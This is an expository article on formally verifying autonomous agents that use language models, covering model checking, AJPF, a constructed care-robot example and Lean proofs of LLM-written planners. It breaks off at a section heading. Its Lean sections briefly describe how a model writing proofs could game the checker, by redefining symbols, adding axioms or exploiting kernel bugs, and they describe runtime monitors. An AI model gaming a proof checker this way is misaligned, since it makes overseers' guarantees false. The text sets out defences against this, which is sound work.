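# Design-Time and Runtime Use of Language Models in Verifiable Agents

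## Design-time use, runtime use and what a formal check proves

An autonomous agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions without a person approving each one. Where a bad choice could injure someone or wreck something expensive, testing may not be enough, so engineers sometimes turn to formal verification, in which they write down in logic what the agent must and must not do, then prove that every possible run of the program complies. Language models, the AI systems that generate text and code, now help build such agents, and some agents also use them while running. The difference between these two uses matters a great deal for the proof.

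*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a wheeled robot that patrols a store of radioactive waste. It drives between waypoints, takes radiation readings and keeps its distance from the storage drums, choosing among plans that people wrote in advance for that mission. Suppose an engineer instead has a language model draft the plans, checks them with a verification tool, fixes any problems it finds and installs the result. The robot then patrols without using the language model. Now suppose the robot stays connected to the model and queries it about where to go next when an aisle is blocked. The verification tool has not checked that answer, because the model generated it after the engineer ran the tool.

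In design-time use, such as the engineer's drafting, a language model produces plans, code or specifications, which people or tools check and fix before deployment. In runtime use, such as the question at the blocked aisle, the deployed agent calls a language model while operating, and the output affects what the agent does. The checked artefact is the exact program, plan or rule set that a verification result applies to.

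Some systems ask the model for a new plan for each task, check the finished plan, and only then execute it. This is runtime use because the model runs after deployment, but each plan is still written and checked before it is executed, as in design-time use. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, classifies the field by whether checking happens before, during or after execution. This classification doesn't depend on when the model writes the plan, so a plan written and approved while the agent is running can still count as checked before execution.

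### Transition systems and model checking

A proof about an agent requires a mathematical model, usually a transition system, which consists of a set of states and the possible steps between them. Merz, in *Model Checking*, defines a transition system as a quadruple (S, I, A, δ), where S is the set of states, I the set of states in which the system may start, A the set of actions, and δ ⊆ S × A × S the transition relation. Each triple in δ gives the state before a possible step, the action, and the state after. Every state has at least one step leading out of it. A trace, or run, is an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that starts in I and follows a step in δ from each state to the next.

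A small example is a robot that has to get through an automatic door. The robot is outside, in the doorway or inside, and the door is open or closed, which makes six states. The robot starts outside with the door closed. It moves forward one position at a time, and only while the door is open. The door can open or close at any moment. Each step changes either the robot's position or the door, but not both.

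A specification is a formal statement of what every trace must satisfy. Engineers often write it in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The operator G means "always" and F means "eventually", so one might demand of the robot:

- G ¬(in doorway ∧ door closed)
- F inside

The requirement that the door never close on the robot is a safety property, meaning that something bad must never happen, so any violation shows up in a finite part of a trace. The robot must also get inside, which is a liveness property because it requires something good to happen eventually. No finite part of a trace can refute it, because the robot might still get in later.

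Model checking settles such questions automatically and exhaustively. *Introduction to model checking* (Clarke, Henzinger and Veith, 2018) describes it as a computer-assisted method for analysing state-transition systems. Here the system can violate the safety property in three steps: the door opens, the robot moves into the doorway, and the door closes. A model checker reports such a trace as a counterexample, so the engineer can see what to fix. If the engineer adds a sensor that stops the door from closing while the robot stands in the doorway, the system can reach every state except the bad one, five of the six, and the safety property holds on all of the infinitely many traces.

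The liveness property still fails because the door may open and close forever while the robot never moves. To exclude this, the engineer has to add a fairness assumption, for instance that a robot that infinitely often has the chance to move will eventually do so. With that assumption, the robot always gets inside.

Real systems differ mainly in size. Merz notes that the number of states typically grows exponentially with the length of the description. Twenty yes-or-no variables already give about a million states.

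A theorem prover checks that each step of a deduction someone has written follows by the rules of logic. It does not go through states, so a single proof can cover more cases than any computer could enumerate. Lean (2026), a widely used theorem prover, is also a programming language, so a program and the proof about it can be written side by side. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) gives the example of zlib, a compression library written in C. A general-purpose AI translated it into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed input returns the original, at every compression level and for every input smaller than 1024³ bytes. However, someone has to find the proof, and a failed attempt does not produce a counterexample, so the claim may be false or just hard to prove. Verifying software this way used to take a great deal of work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, cites the operating system kernel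 seL4, whose 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. Language models are now reducing that work.

### BDI agents and their plan rules

Many of the agents that researchers verify are BDI agents, short for beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the plans it has committed to. A conventional BDI agent does not make up its behaviour as it goes along. It selects from a plan library, a set of rules that each have an event, a condition and a list of actions. In AgentSpeak, one of the languages for programming such agents, a rule for the doorway might look like this:

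`+!be_inside : door_open <- enter_doorway; move_inside.`

The event is the arrival of a new goal, to be inside. The condition after the colon is that the agent believes the door is open, and the actions follow the arrow. A second rule for a closed door could make the agent wait and then pursue the goal again.

Because the rule's condition is about a belief, a proof about the rule is also about beliefs. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2018), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues therefore prove G B ¬bad, that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening, rather than the more desirable G ¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens. They work out from the agent's program which perceptions could reach the agent and have the model checker explore every combination, so the result holds whatever the sensors report. This guarantees the agent's decisions but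 not their effects in the world. If the door sensor reports "open" when the door is closed, the robot drives into the door without violating the property.

This result is weaker than most people would hope for from the word "verified", but it is achievable. The alternative is to model the physical world in detail, but Dennis and colleagues object that this puts the assumptions deep inside the model, where users may never see them.

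### Untrusted authors and trusted checkers

None of these methods depends on who wrote the program. The result about the doorway follows from the states and the steps, so it would be the same whether the rules came from a senior engineer, a student or a language model that had misunderstood part of the request. Kleppmann points out that hallucination does no harm when a language model writes a proof, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

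The idea goes back to *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996), which describes how an operating system kernel can run a program from an untrusted source. The kernel publishes a safety policy, the program's producer attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it, and the kernel checks the proof. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) gives the details. An algorithm computes a logical formula from the code, called the verification condition, and a proof of this formula guarantees that the code obeys the policy. The producer computes the formula and proves it. The consumer, here the kernel, computes the formula again from the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves it.

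Recomputing the formula ties the proof to one particular piece of code. If somebody tampers with the code or the proof in transit, validation usually fails, and if it succeeds, the altered code is still safe. A cryptographic signature establishes only who produced a program, and Necula notes that trusted people make errors too. The consumer has to trust only the simple validation algorithm and the soundness of its own policy. After one validation, the program can run many times without further checks.

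Necula's main example also shows how little a verified property may cover. A hand-optimised assembly routine adds up the numbers in a list. The policy requires, roughly, that the routine read only valid memory and return an integer, so a routine that ignored the list and always returned zero would also pass.

In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman applied similar reasoning to compilers. Proving a compiler correct once and for all is very hard, and the proof must be redone after every change, which discourages improvements. They proposed checking each run instead. After the compiler translates a program, an analyser compares the output with the source and produces either a proof script or a counterexample. The translation is accepted only if a separate proof checker, so simple that a person could almost verify it by reading it, confirms the proof. The check does not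 depend on how the compiler produced its output.

That carries over well to language models, which nobody knows how to prove correct and which developers replace every few months. But a compiler starts from a source program, whose exact meaning serves as the specification. A language model often starts from a request in English, so someone still has to supply a formal specification.

Aviation has a comparable but less mathematical rule. DO-178C, the 2011 standard for airborne software, requires some development tools to undergo "qualification", a process that establishes confidence in the tool. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a non-mandatory circular from the US aviation regulator, accepts the standard's section on this, together with a companion document, as a method for tool qualification. According to the Forum for Aeronautical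 Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a user-group paper without official standing, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. A tool that could introduce errors into the software doesn't need qualification if others verify its output independently of the tool. Typical projects don't qualify their compiler, for example, because they test the compiled program. A tool that generates source code for the most critical level of software has to meet 76 objectives if nobody reviews that code.

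Read literally, this rule would let a team draft flight software with an unqualified language model, as long as independent verification covered everything the model wrote. But verification here can mean review and testing, and both miss errors that a proof would rule out. Checking tools cannot introduce errors into the software but can miss them, so they also need qualification unless someone independently verifies their output.

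### What a guarantee depends on

A formal check removes the need to trust a program's author, but it still requires trust in the checker, the specification, the model of the environment, and the claim that the deployed program is the one that was checked.

Two bugs reported in July 2026 qualify Kleppmann's claim that it is "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a proof checker. Both affected Lean, in which a small kernel makes the final check of every proof. Lean's release note of 22 July 2026 reports a bug, found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, including a false one. The recommended procedure for checking possibly dishonest proofs was still safe. Lean's release note of 28 July 2026 reports another such bug, which could be exploited even under the recommended procedure.

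The usual defence is to run several independently written kernels and look for disagreement. Nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, did not share the second bug, but Ramana Kumar, who had discovered that bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. The developers have fixed all three bugs, and an honest mistake would rarely have triggered them. A language model that has thousands of attempts and succeeds whenever the checker accepts might be more likely to trigger such bugs.

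The specification needs to be trusted because the checker compares the program only with that formal statement. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to shift to the specification as proofs become easier to produce. Dantas and colleagues already call specification the bottleneck for language-model agents, especially when a model also writes the specification. Aviation is in the same position. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstruct the argument implicit in DO-178C and observe that it fundamentally relies on the system requirements.

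A proof does not cover what the model of the environment leaves out. Merz discusses the Needham–Schroeder protocol, a method for two parties to authenticate each other over an insecure network, in which model checking exposed a flaw some 17 years after publication. To keep the analysis feasible, Merz's model has only three participants, limits each honest one to a single session, and lets the intruder remember only one message. The tool confirms that a repaired version of the protocol has all the required properties, but Merz cautions that this does not prove the protocol correct, because the check would not detect attacks that mix several sessions. The doorway proof has the same limit. It assumes a sensor that stops the door from closing on the robot. If that sensor has failed, the theorem is still true of the model but guarantees nothing about the robot in the actual building.

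Finally, the program that runs must be the same one that passed the check. Engineers often check a simplified model of a program and then rely on the program matching it. Luckcuck and colleagues avoid this step with AJPF, a tool that checks the agent's actual code offline, though the software that executes the code must still be trusted. Even then, something can go wrong when the checked code is loaded onto the machine. For software that operators load into aircraft equipment, the FAA asks for protection against corruption and partial loading, and for a way to verify the part number after loading. These precautions work for a file that stays the same after the check, but a language model that supplies new rules or decisions during operation may give the agent behaviour that was never in the file.

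## A care robot checked before deployment, with a language model added in four places

When a language model is added to a running agent, how much of a proof still holds depends on which part of the agent the model replaces. A BDI agent's beliefs, rules and method of choosing among the rules are separate parts of the program, so a language model can replace one without changing the others. AJPF, the tool that checks an agent's actual code, works on these same parts.

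### How AJPF checks an agent

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is built on Java PathFinder, a Java virtual machine that can backtrack. Wherever an execution could continue in more than one way, the machine stores the current state, follows one continuation, then returns and follows the next. If it reaches a state it has already visited, it drops that branch. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes how an interpreter written in Java runs the agent's program, while Java PathFinder runs the interpreter. Exploring every execution of the Java code therefore explores every execution of the agent.

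In each cycle, a BDI agent takes in perceptions, updates its beliefs, picks an intention, looks for a plan rule if the intention has none yet, and carries out the next step. AJPF represents the property as a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that reads infinite sequences, and searches for a run of the agent that violates the property. It normally compares the agent and the automaton only at the end of a cycle. This keeps the number of states down, but the check can miss a belief that the agent adds and drops within one cycle.

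When a property contains "B fallen", the agent counts as believing `fallen` if that statement follows from its stored beliefs under the inference rules of its own language. A machine can check such a property because it concerns the contents of a data structure. AJPF does not handle beliefs about other agents' beliefs.

There is no world to perceive during the check, so AJPF has to generate the perceptions. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) use the example of a car's cruise control with four possible perceptions: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. Each time the agent would query its sensors, AJPF supplies a subset of the four instead, and it branches to cover all 16 subsets. The exploration therefore includes sequences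 that are unlikely on a real road, such as a driver pressing both pedals in every other cycle. The short piece of code that does this draws a random number to pick a subset, and the backtracking machine treats the draw as another point where execution can branch.

AJPF is slow, but it proves results about the program itself. For the cruise control, it needed 7,378 states and about 12 minutes to prove that, once the car has believed it safe to accelerate, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. In the 2011 paper, Dennis and colleagues also ran AJPF on two simulated robots that collect rubbish, which took nine hours for 23,655 states. Spin, a conventional model checker, had covered 333,413 states in 65 seconds on an earlier translation of the same example.

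### An aircraft that picks the least bad plan

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used AJPF to check the ethical choices of an agent that flies an unmanned aircraft. Normally the agent follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air, the regulations pilots must obey. If no such plan applies, or the available plans have failed, the agent requests new ones from an external planner, which labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate. These concerns are ranked by seriousness, and the agent prefers the plan whose worst violation is least serious. If plans tie, it prefers the one with fewer violations.

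In the verified scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the rules require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then returns three plans. Turning left breaks the turn-right rule, which has rank 2. Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft, which has rank 4 and is the most serious concern. An emergency landing carries the same risk, breaks the minimum height rule, and risks hitting something on the ground. The agent turns left, and when that fails, it returns to base.

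The property consists of four formulas, one for each concern. With φ₄ as the concern about hitting an aircraft, the last of them is:

- G (B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

Whenever the agent believes that its selected plan risks hitting an aircraft, it also believes that every untried plan does. The formulas for less serious concerns also list the more serious ones. Together, the formulas establish that if the agent picks a plan that violates some concern, every alternative violates something at least as serious. AJPF let the intruder appear and disappear at any point, so that each plan could succeed or fail. It checked each formula in 21 to 25 seconds, using 54 states.

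Dennis and colleagues wrote a stand-in planner by hand for each scenario, so AJPF checked only the choice among these three plans, not whether their labels were correct. If a label were missing, the agent would choose as though the danger did not exist, and all four formulas would still hold. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues include this qualification in the abstract of a later journal article, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), where they write that the agent executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The researchers also had to make the agent store extra beliefs about its own plans so that the formulas could refer to them. They call this undesirable because beliefs that exist only for the check can still affect how the program runs.

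The ranking has to be right too, and the earlier paper contains an example of how it might not be. In another of its scenarios, the brakes fail on the runway. In the prose, hitting a manned aircraft is the gravest concern and damaging the agent's own aircraft is the least grave. The abridged code printed with it reverses these ranks, so under the paper's definition of "more ethical", the agent would continue straight towards the manned aircraft. This is probably a mistake in preparing the listing, since Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left. But a check that the agent obeys its policy would pass with either ranking.

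### A care robot with three rules

The following example is constructed, and small enough to check by hand. A care robot is in a room with the person it looks after. It must phone for help before leaving a room in which it believes someone has fallen. It has two possible perceptions, `fallen` and `tea`, the second meaning that someone has asked for tea. It adds a third belief, `called`, by itself after phoning. In each cycle the robot receives its perceptions and follows the first rule whose condition holds:

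1. `+!next : fallen & ~called <- phone_help; +called.`
2. `+!next : called <- leave_room.`
3. `+!next : ~fallen & ~called <- wait.`

The sign `~` means that the robot does not have the belief. Once it has phoned, the robot leaves to open the front door for the helpers, and there the example ends. The requirement is a safety property:

- G ¬(leave_room ∧ B fallen ∧ ¬B called)

Here "leave_room" is true in the cycle in which the robot leaves, and the beliefs are the ones it had when it chose to leave. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating such formulas into natural language so that people without formal training, who in this case would be the care staff, can compare them with what they wanted.

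Each of the three beliefs can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations, and exactly one rule applies in each. Only the second rule makes the robot leave, and it requires `called`, so the requirement holds on every trace, whatever the sensors report. The liveness property G (B fallen → F B called) also holds, assuming the phoning action finishes. It states that whenever the robot believes someone has fallen, it eventually believes it has phoned.

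### A faulty rule written before the check

The robot cannot fetch tea yet, so an engineer asks a language model for a rule. The model writes "on a request for tea, leave the room", and the engineer puts it at the top of the list:

`+!next : tea <- leave_room.`

A checker that explores every combination of perceptions finds this trace:

1. The robot is in the room and has none of the three beliefs.
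2. `fallen` and `tea` arrive in the same cycle.
3. The tea rule and the phone rule both apply. The tea rule comes first, so the robot leaves without having phoned.

This is the only one of the eight combinations in which the new rule does harm, and a tester could easily miss it. The robot phones after a fall and leaves after a request for tea, both as intended. If the request comes one cycle after the fall, the robot has already phoned, so the problem arises only when both occur in the same cycle. The checker finds the case because it supplies all four subsets of the two perceptions in every cycle, including the one a tester might think too implausible to try.

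The engineer changes the condition to `tea & ~fallen`, runs the checker again and gets a proof. The language model has no further role in the robot, and its mistake required one extra run of the checker.

### When a result carries over

The other three placements leave a model in the deployed robot, so the deployed system is no longer simply the checked one. To compare them, let C be the set of traces of the checked system and D the set of traces of the deployed system. Let P be the set of all traces that satisfy some property. The checker has established that C ⊆ P. If every trace of the deployed system is also a trace of the checked one, then

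D ⊆ C ⊆ P,

and the property holds for the deployed system too. Nothing in this argument refers to how the language model works or how good it is. The model only has to be unable to take the robot outside C.

AJPF's treatment of sensors already relies on this. Its simulated environment allows any sensor input to arrive at any time, so it covers every real environment, where only some inputs arrive. Dennis and colleagues call this a coarse over-approximation of the world in their paper on practical verification. The checker can raise false alarms about violations that depend on something that never happens, but it won't miss a violation that could occur in a real environment.

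The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A deployed system can have traces outside C and still satisfy the property, but the check is then no evidence that it does, and showing this requires another argument.

### Beliefs from a fixed list

Suppose the robot keeps its checked rules, including the repaired tea rule, and a language model interprets what the microphones pick up. In each cycle the model may report `fallen`, `tea`, both or neither, and ordinary code discards any other output. Nobody can predict which of the four the model will report, but the checker has tried them all in every cycle. So D ⊆ C, and the robot still always phones before leaving a room in which it believes someone has fallen, even if the model's reports are random.

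A robot like that would be useless. If a person has fallen and asks for a cup of tea while lying on the floor, and the model reports only `tea`, the robot leaves them there. The requirement about beliefs still holds, as it does when the doorway robot's sensor reports a closed door as open. How often this happens depends on how well the model recognises falls, which someone would have to measure. The requirement also holds if the model reports a fall that never happened and the robot calls an ambulance.

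The list is also safe only if it is limited to beliefs that the checker treated as free inputs, in this case `fallen` and `tea`. If the interface also accepted `called`, the model could report it after hearing a visitor mention an ambulance. The robot would then follow its second rule and leave without having phoned anybody. This trace is not in C, because in the checked system `called` appears only after a phone call. Checking the formula would not reveal the failure, since it refers to the belief `called` and not to the call itself.

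### A choice among checked rules

Suppose the engineer had instead repaired the tea rule by moving it below the phone rule, without changing its condition. The robot follows the first rule that applies, so after a fall it would always phone before reaching the tea rule. A checker that follows the same order would correctly pass the new list for this robot.

Then someone adds a language model that receives the applicable rules in each cycle and picks one. When the robot believes both `fallen` and `tea`, the phone rule and the tea rule both apply. The model picks the tea rule, and the robot leaves without phoning. The model added no rules to the checked file, but the trace is not in C because the checker never tried the second applicable rule.

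Real tools differ in how they choose among applicable plans. By default, the toolkit beneath AJPF takes the first applicable plan in a list, though the designer of an agent language can replace that rule. In *CAN-verify*, Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues note that Gwendolen, a language that AJPF can check, selects only the first applicable plan, while the semantics of BDI languages usually allow any. Their tool for the CAN language explores all possible executions. The framework in *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, by Archibald, Calder and colleagues, does too, and its selection rule may take any plan whose condition holds.

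A checker of this kind would reject the robot's reordered list and report the same trace as before. Once the engineer had added the missing condition, the proof would cover every choice the model could make. The engineer should therefore check the version that leaves the choice open before letting the model choose.

The wider search also finds mistakes that depend on the order of steps. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a drone analyses dust and takes photographs at the same time. Some ways of interleaving the two tasks fail, possibly because both need the same memory and storage, while doing one task after the other always succeeds. The wider search takes more time, however. For a robot that patrols a building, constructing the model took a couple of seconds with few floors and a couple of hours as the number of floors rose towards 20.

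### A rule added after the check

In the last placement, the robot goes into service with its original three rules. Some weeks later a resident tells it to fetch tea when asked. The robot obtains a rule from a language model and puts it at the top of its list:

`+!next : tea <- leave_room.`

This is the same faulty rule as before, in the same position, and it allows the same trace, in which `fallen` and `tea` arrive together and the robot leaves without phoning. But the checker ran weeks ago, on the other three rules. Its result still holds for those three, but nothing in the robot checks the fourth against the requirement. The mistake may go unnoticed until the robot has left a fallen person alone without phoning.

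Researchers have built BDI agents that add plans while running, and the ethical aircraft is also designed to add plans from the external planner to its library during flight. However, AJPF checked it with three plans known in advance. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), which looks back on this work, describes planning and learning as inherently challenging to verify. A search through 54 states with three fixed plans does not prove that the aircraft's selection procedure handles every other set of plans correctly, though it may well do so.

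Running the checker again before using the new rule would restore the first placement. This would take almost no time for the care robot. For an agent the size of the cruise control, it could take 12 minutes, and the agent would have to work without the rule until the check finished.

Restricting what new rules may do can also preserve part of the guarantee. Suppose the robot accepts only added rules that neither leave the room nor change its beliefs, such as one for reading the news aloud. The deployed robot can then produce traces that were never checked, but it can still leave only by its original second rule, which requires `called`. The safety property therefore holds whatever the model writes. The liveness property could still fail, because if the news rule is at the top of the list and always applies, the robot will keep reading headlines to someone who has fallen and never phone.

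### Stalls, delays and things that are merely possible

A model that returns no answer can break liveness without adding any rule. Suppose the robot has just come to believe `fallen` and waits indefinitely for the model to choose a rule. The robot never leaves the room, so the safety property holds, but it also never phones, so the liveness property fails. In the checked system every cycle ends with an action, so C contains no run that stops permanently in the middle of a cycle.

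Safety properties still hold during the stall because any violation would show up in a finite part of the run. Each finite part of the stalled run is the beginning of some checked trace, and no checked trace contains a violation. Liveness properties concern the whole run, so the check guarantees them only if the whole run is in C. A two-second time limit solves this problem here. If the robot follows the first applicable rule whenever the model has not answered in time, every cycle ends and the run is again one the checker has covered.

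Even then, "eventually" may be too late for someone with a head injury. Archibald and colleagues deliberately leave out how long a reasoning cycle takes, because it depends on the hardware and is hard to predict at the design stage. Under a model like theirs, a robot that takes 40 seconds to choose each action has the same traces as one that reacts at once.

Trace inclusion also does not guarantee that properties about what can happen are preserved. For example, CAN-verify has a built-in check for whether at least one execution completes a task successfully, and this result may no longer hold when the set of traces shrinks. The checker had shown that the robot could serve tea, but if the model that chooses among rules never picks the tea rule, the robot will remain safe but never serve any.

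### Monitoring the assumptions about the environment

The account so far assumes that the checker tries every combination of perceptions in every cycle. This is impractical for larger agents because each additional perception doubles the number of combinations. Ferrando and colleagues also verified an agent that drives a simulated version of the Mars rover Curiosity. The agent has eight possible perceptions, and so 256 combinations. AJPF ran out of memory without restrictions, but finished after they added nine assumptions, for example that the agent never perceives the rover's mast as open and closed at once.

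They write such assumptions in a small English-like language. They can use it to state that one belief occurs only while another holds, that one comes before another, or that an action causes a belief. For the cruise control, they assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, which rules out four of the 16 subsets, and that the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated. The check then covered 2,947 states instead of 7,378 and took four and a half minutes instead of 12.

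Each assumption removes traces from C, and a wrong one can remove a trace that would have revealed a fault. Suppose the care robot's engineer tells the checker that `fallen` and `tea` never arrive together, reasonably thinking that people who have just fallen do not ask for tea. The original faulty rule, at the top of the list and without any condition about falls, now passes because the checker no longer searches the only combination that causes a violation.

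Assumptions are not always so visible. Archibald and colleagues say their method covers all possible behaviours in all possible environments, but "possible" here means allowed by their model. In their example of a patrolling drone, the weather may turn harsh at any moment but always clears once the drone has waited, so the model excludes storms that outlast the wait.

Ferrando and colleagues deal with this by using each assumption twice. One program translates it into both the simulated environment for AJPF and a monitor that observes the deployed agent's incoming beliefs and its actions. To test this, they changed the cruise control so that the driver could always override it. The property from the earlier check was then false in the unrestricted environment, because a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions stops the car from ever braking. It was true under the assumption that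 drivers accelerate only when it is safe. In the simulator, accelerating when it was unsafe could make the car crash. The monitor logged the broken assumption at the moment of acceleration, which showed that the system was in an unverified state. The monitor took about half a millisecond on average to process an event.

This gives a weaker but usable guarantee. As long as the agent runs its checked code and the monitor has reported nothing, the run so far is the beginning of a checked trace, so no safety violation has occurred. After a report, the proof no longer applies and something else has to take over. As the crash shows, a log entry is not enough. Ferrando and colleagues suggest combining the monitor with a failsafe system or a human. If `fallen` and `tea` arrive together, the care robot could phone for help and stay where it is, provided the monitor runs before the robot chooses a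 rule.

This kind of monitor suits a language model that supplies beliefs, since the model may well report combinations that the engineer ruled out. It doesn't detect a false report that fits the assumptions, such as `tea` alone while someone is lying on the floor. It also doesn't help against the rule added after deployment if the original check allowed every combination of perceptions, because the environment then breaks no assumption when the robot leaves. Stopping the robot at the door would take a monitor that compares the robot's proposed actions with the requirement, and such monitors also have limits.

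## Planning programs written by a model and proved correct in Lean

The care robot has only three beliefs, so a checker can go through all eight combinations. Many planning programs have no limit on their possible inputs. A delivery planner, for example, may have to handle ten parcels today and ten thousand next year. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such programs, along with proofs that they work on every input that meets stated conditions. The model finishes its work before the program is deployed, so this is design-time use.

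The programs solve generalized planning problems. In ordinary planning, a domain describes the kinds of facts and actions that exist, usually in the language PDDL. An instance adds particular objects, an initial state and a goal, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from that state to the goal. A generalized plan is a program that takes any instance of a domain and returns a plan for it. Definitions differ on which instances the program must handle. *GenePlan* (2026) defines the problem over a finite set of instances, whereas *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) also allows infinite sets and counts a policy as a solution only if it solves every instance in the set. Stein and Jain's group aims to handle infinite sets.

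The main example is the Spanner domain. A man starts at a shed and has to tighten some loose nuts at a gate. One-way links lead from the shed through a series of locations to the gate. Spanners lie along the route, and each can tighten only one nut. The man can walk along a link, pick up a spanner or tighten a nut, but he can't go back for a spanner he has passed. One strategy works for any number of nuts, provided there are at least as many spanners. The man picks up every spanner on the way to the gate, then uses a different one on each nut.

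### Programs that passed every test

Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to write such programs in Python. If a program failed on a training instance, GPT-4 could revise it, up to four times. The researchers then tested the final program on larger instances. In the Spanner domain, the programs solved only 10% of the test instances over ten runs. GPT-4 often wrongly assumed that the man in these problems could walk along the links in both directions.

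*Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (Stein, Hodel and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same first author, had the model write its strategy in pseudocode and correct it before writing any Python. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the best of three runs solved every test instance in 14 of 17 domains. Generating the programs for all the domains cost about $5.50.

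The largest Spanner test instance had 64 objects, so a program that failed only on instances with more objects would also have passed. Stein, Hodel and colleagues read the programs that had passed every test and concluded that they solve every instance the benchmark generators can produce, at any size. So no faulty program had passed the tests in these 14 domains, but it took an expert to establish that, and someone would have to read a program again after changing it.

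Earlier methods could already automate such arguments. *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning* (2022) describes a system that takes a simpler, abstract version of a problem and proves that its solutions carry over to the original. The system did this within seconds for every domain tested. According to Stein and colleagues, however, this line of work has succeeded only on simple domains or restricted sets of instances, such as clearing a single block or delivering packages with one vehicle.

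### From a planning domain to a theorem

The new method first translates the PDDL domain into Lean using a converter, an ordinary program that contains no language model. Objects become natural numbers, and each kind of fact becomes a function that returns true or false. For example, if the man is object 0 and the shed is object 7, then at(0, 7) is true at the start. Each action becomes two functions, one that checks whether the action is possible and one that returns the resulting state. Stein and colleagues argue that a plan solves a PDDL instance exactly when the translated plan solves the translated instance. Lean does not check this argument or the converter's code, so users have to trust both.

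GPT-5.6 Sol then writes a Lean function, `solve`, which takes an initial state s and a goal g and returns a list of actions. The model works from a pseudocode strategy that the researchers took from the earlier Python study, checked, and revised where necessary. The function must first solve six small instances, and VAL, a standard plan validator, checks its plans. If `solve` fails on a valid instance, the theorem is false and cannot be proved.

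With π standing for the plan that `solve` returns for s and g, the theorem is:

∀ s, g: ValidInit(s) ∧ ValidGoal(s, g) → ValidPlan(π, s) ∧ SatisfiesGoal(runPlan(π, s), g)

In words, whenever the initial state and the goal meet the stated constraints, each action in the plan is possible when it is taken, and the final state satisfies the goal. Both parts of the conclusion are necessary, because runPlan computes an action's effects without checking whether the action is possible. For example, if a plan had the man tighten all the nuts while still in the shed and empty-handed, runPlan would compute a final state that satisfies the goal. Only ValidPlan rules this plan out.

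This theorem guarantees more than the care robot's safety property because the plan has to reach its goal. It also assumes more about the world. AJPF let the robot's perceptions change in every cycle, whereas `solve` computes the whole plan at the start. The theorem then assumes that each action has exactly the effects in the PDDL file. If the man loses a spanner partway through, the theorem no longer applies to the rest of the plan.

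### What people supply and what the model writes

The constraints ValidInit and ValidGoal come from people. PDDL has no way to describe a set of instances, so benchmarks usually leave this to the code of the program that generates them. Stein and colleagues wrote the constraints out in Lean, using the generators, sample instances and descriptions of the domains. For Spanner they include the following:

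- There are at least as many spanners as nuts.
- No location can be reached from itself by following links.
- All nuts are loose at the start, and the goal requires all of them to be tightened.

People also supply state invariants, which are facts that hold at the start and stay true after every action. For example, each nut is always either tightened or loose. The model could derive these facts from the initial constraints and the actions, but supplying them saves it work. The model still has to prove that every action takes a valid state to another valid state.

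People provide the PDDL domain, the constraints, the invariants, a reviewed strategy and the six small instances. The converter produces the Lean version of the domain, and another program that uses no language model generates routine lemmas about which facts each action changes. The model writes `solve`, the proofs that actions preserve validity, and the proof of the main theorem.

Mistakes that make the constraints too strict can go unnoticed, because the proof may succeed but cover fewer instances than its users think. In the extreme case, the constraints contradict one another, so no instance satisfies them and even a program that always returns an empty plan has a valid proof. If the constraints are too loose, for example because someone forgot to require enough spanners, some instances that satisfy them have no solution, so no proof of the theorem exists. The failure to prove it gives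 people a reason to look for the mistake.

### How the model writes the proof

Stein and colleagues first asked the model for the complete proof in a single response. If Lean reported an error, the model received the message and wrote the whole proof again, up to six times. This worked in seven domains. In the other six, the model's first response was that a complete proof was too complex to give all at once.

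For those six, the researchers instead asked the model for a sketch that lists the lemmas it needs, some of which it may leave unproved at first. Lean checks the parts of the sketch one by one, and the model repairs only the part that fails. The process stops if repairs to the same part fail six times in a row. The main theorem counts as proved only when every lemma is proved.

Nobody needs to trust the author of a proof that a reliable checker accepts. But a model that writes Lean code could change what is being checked, for example by redefining a symbol in the theorem or adding an axiom from which the theorem follows trivially. Stein and colleagues therefore reject code with custom notation or macros, require the theorem to appear exactly as they wrote it, and allow only Lean's standard axioms. They also rebuild the finished file from scratch and run Lean's standalone checker on it, in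 case something got past the kernel during the incremental repairs. These checks don't protect against a bug in the kernel itself.

### Why induction covers every size

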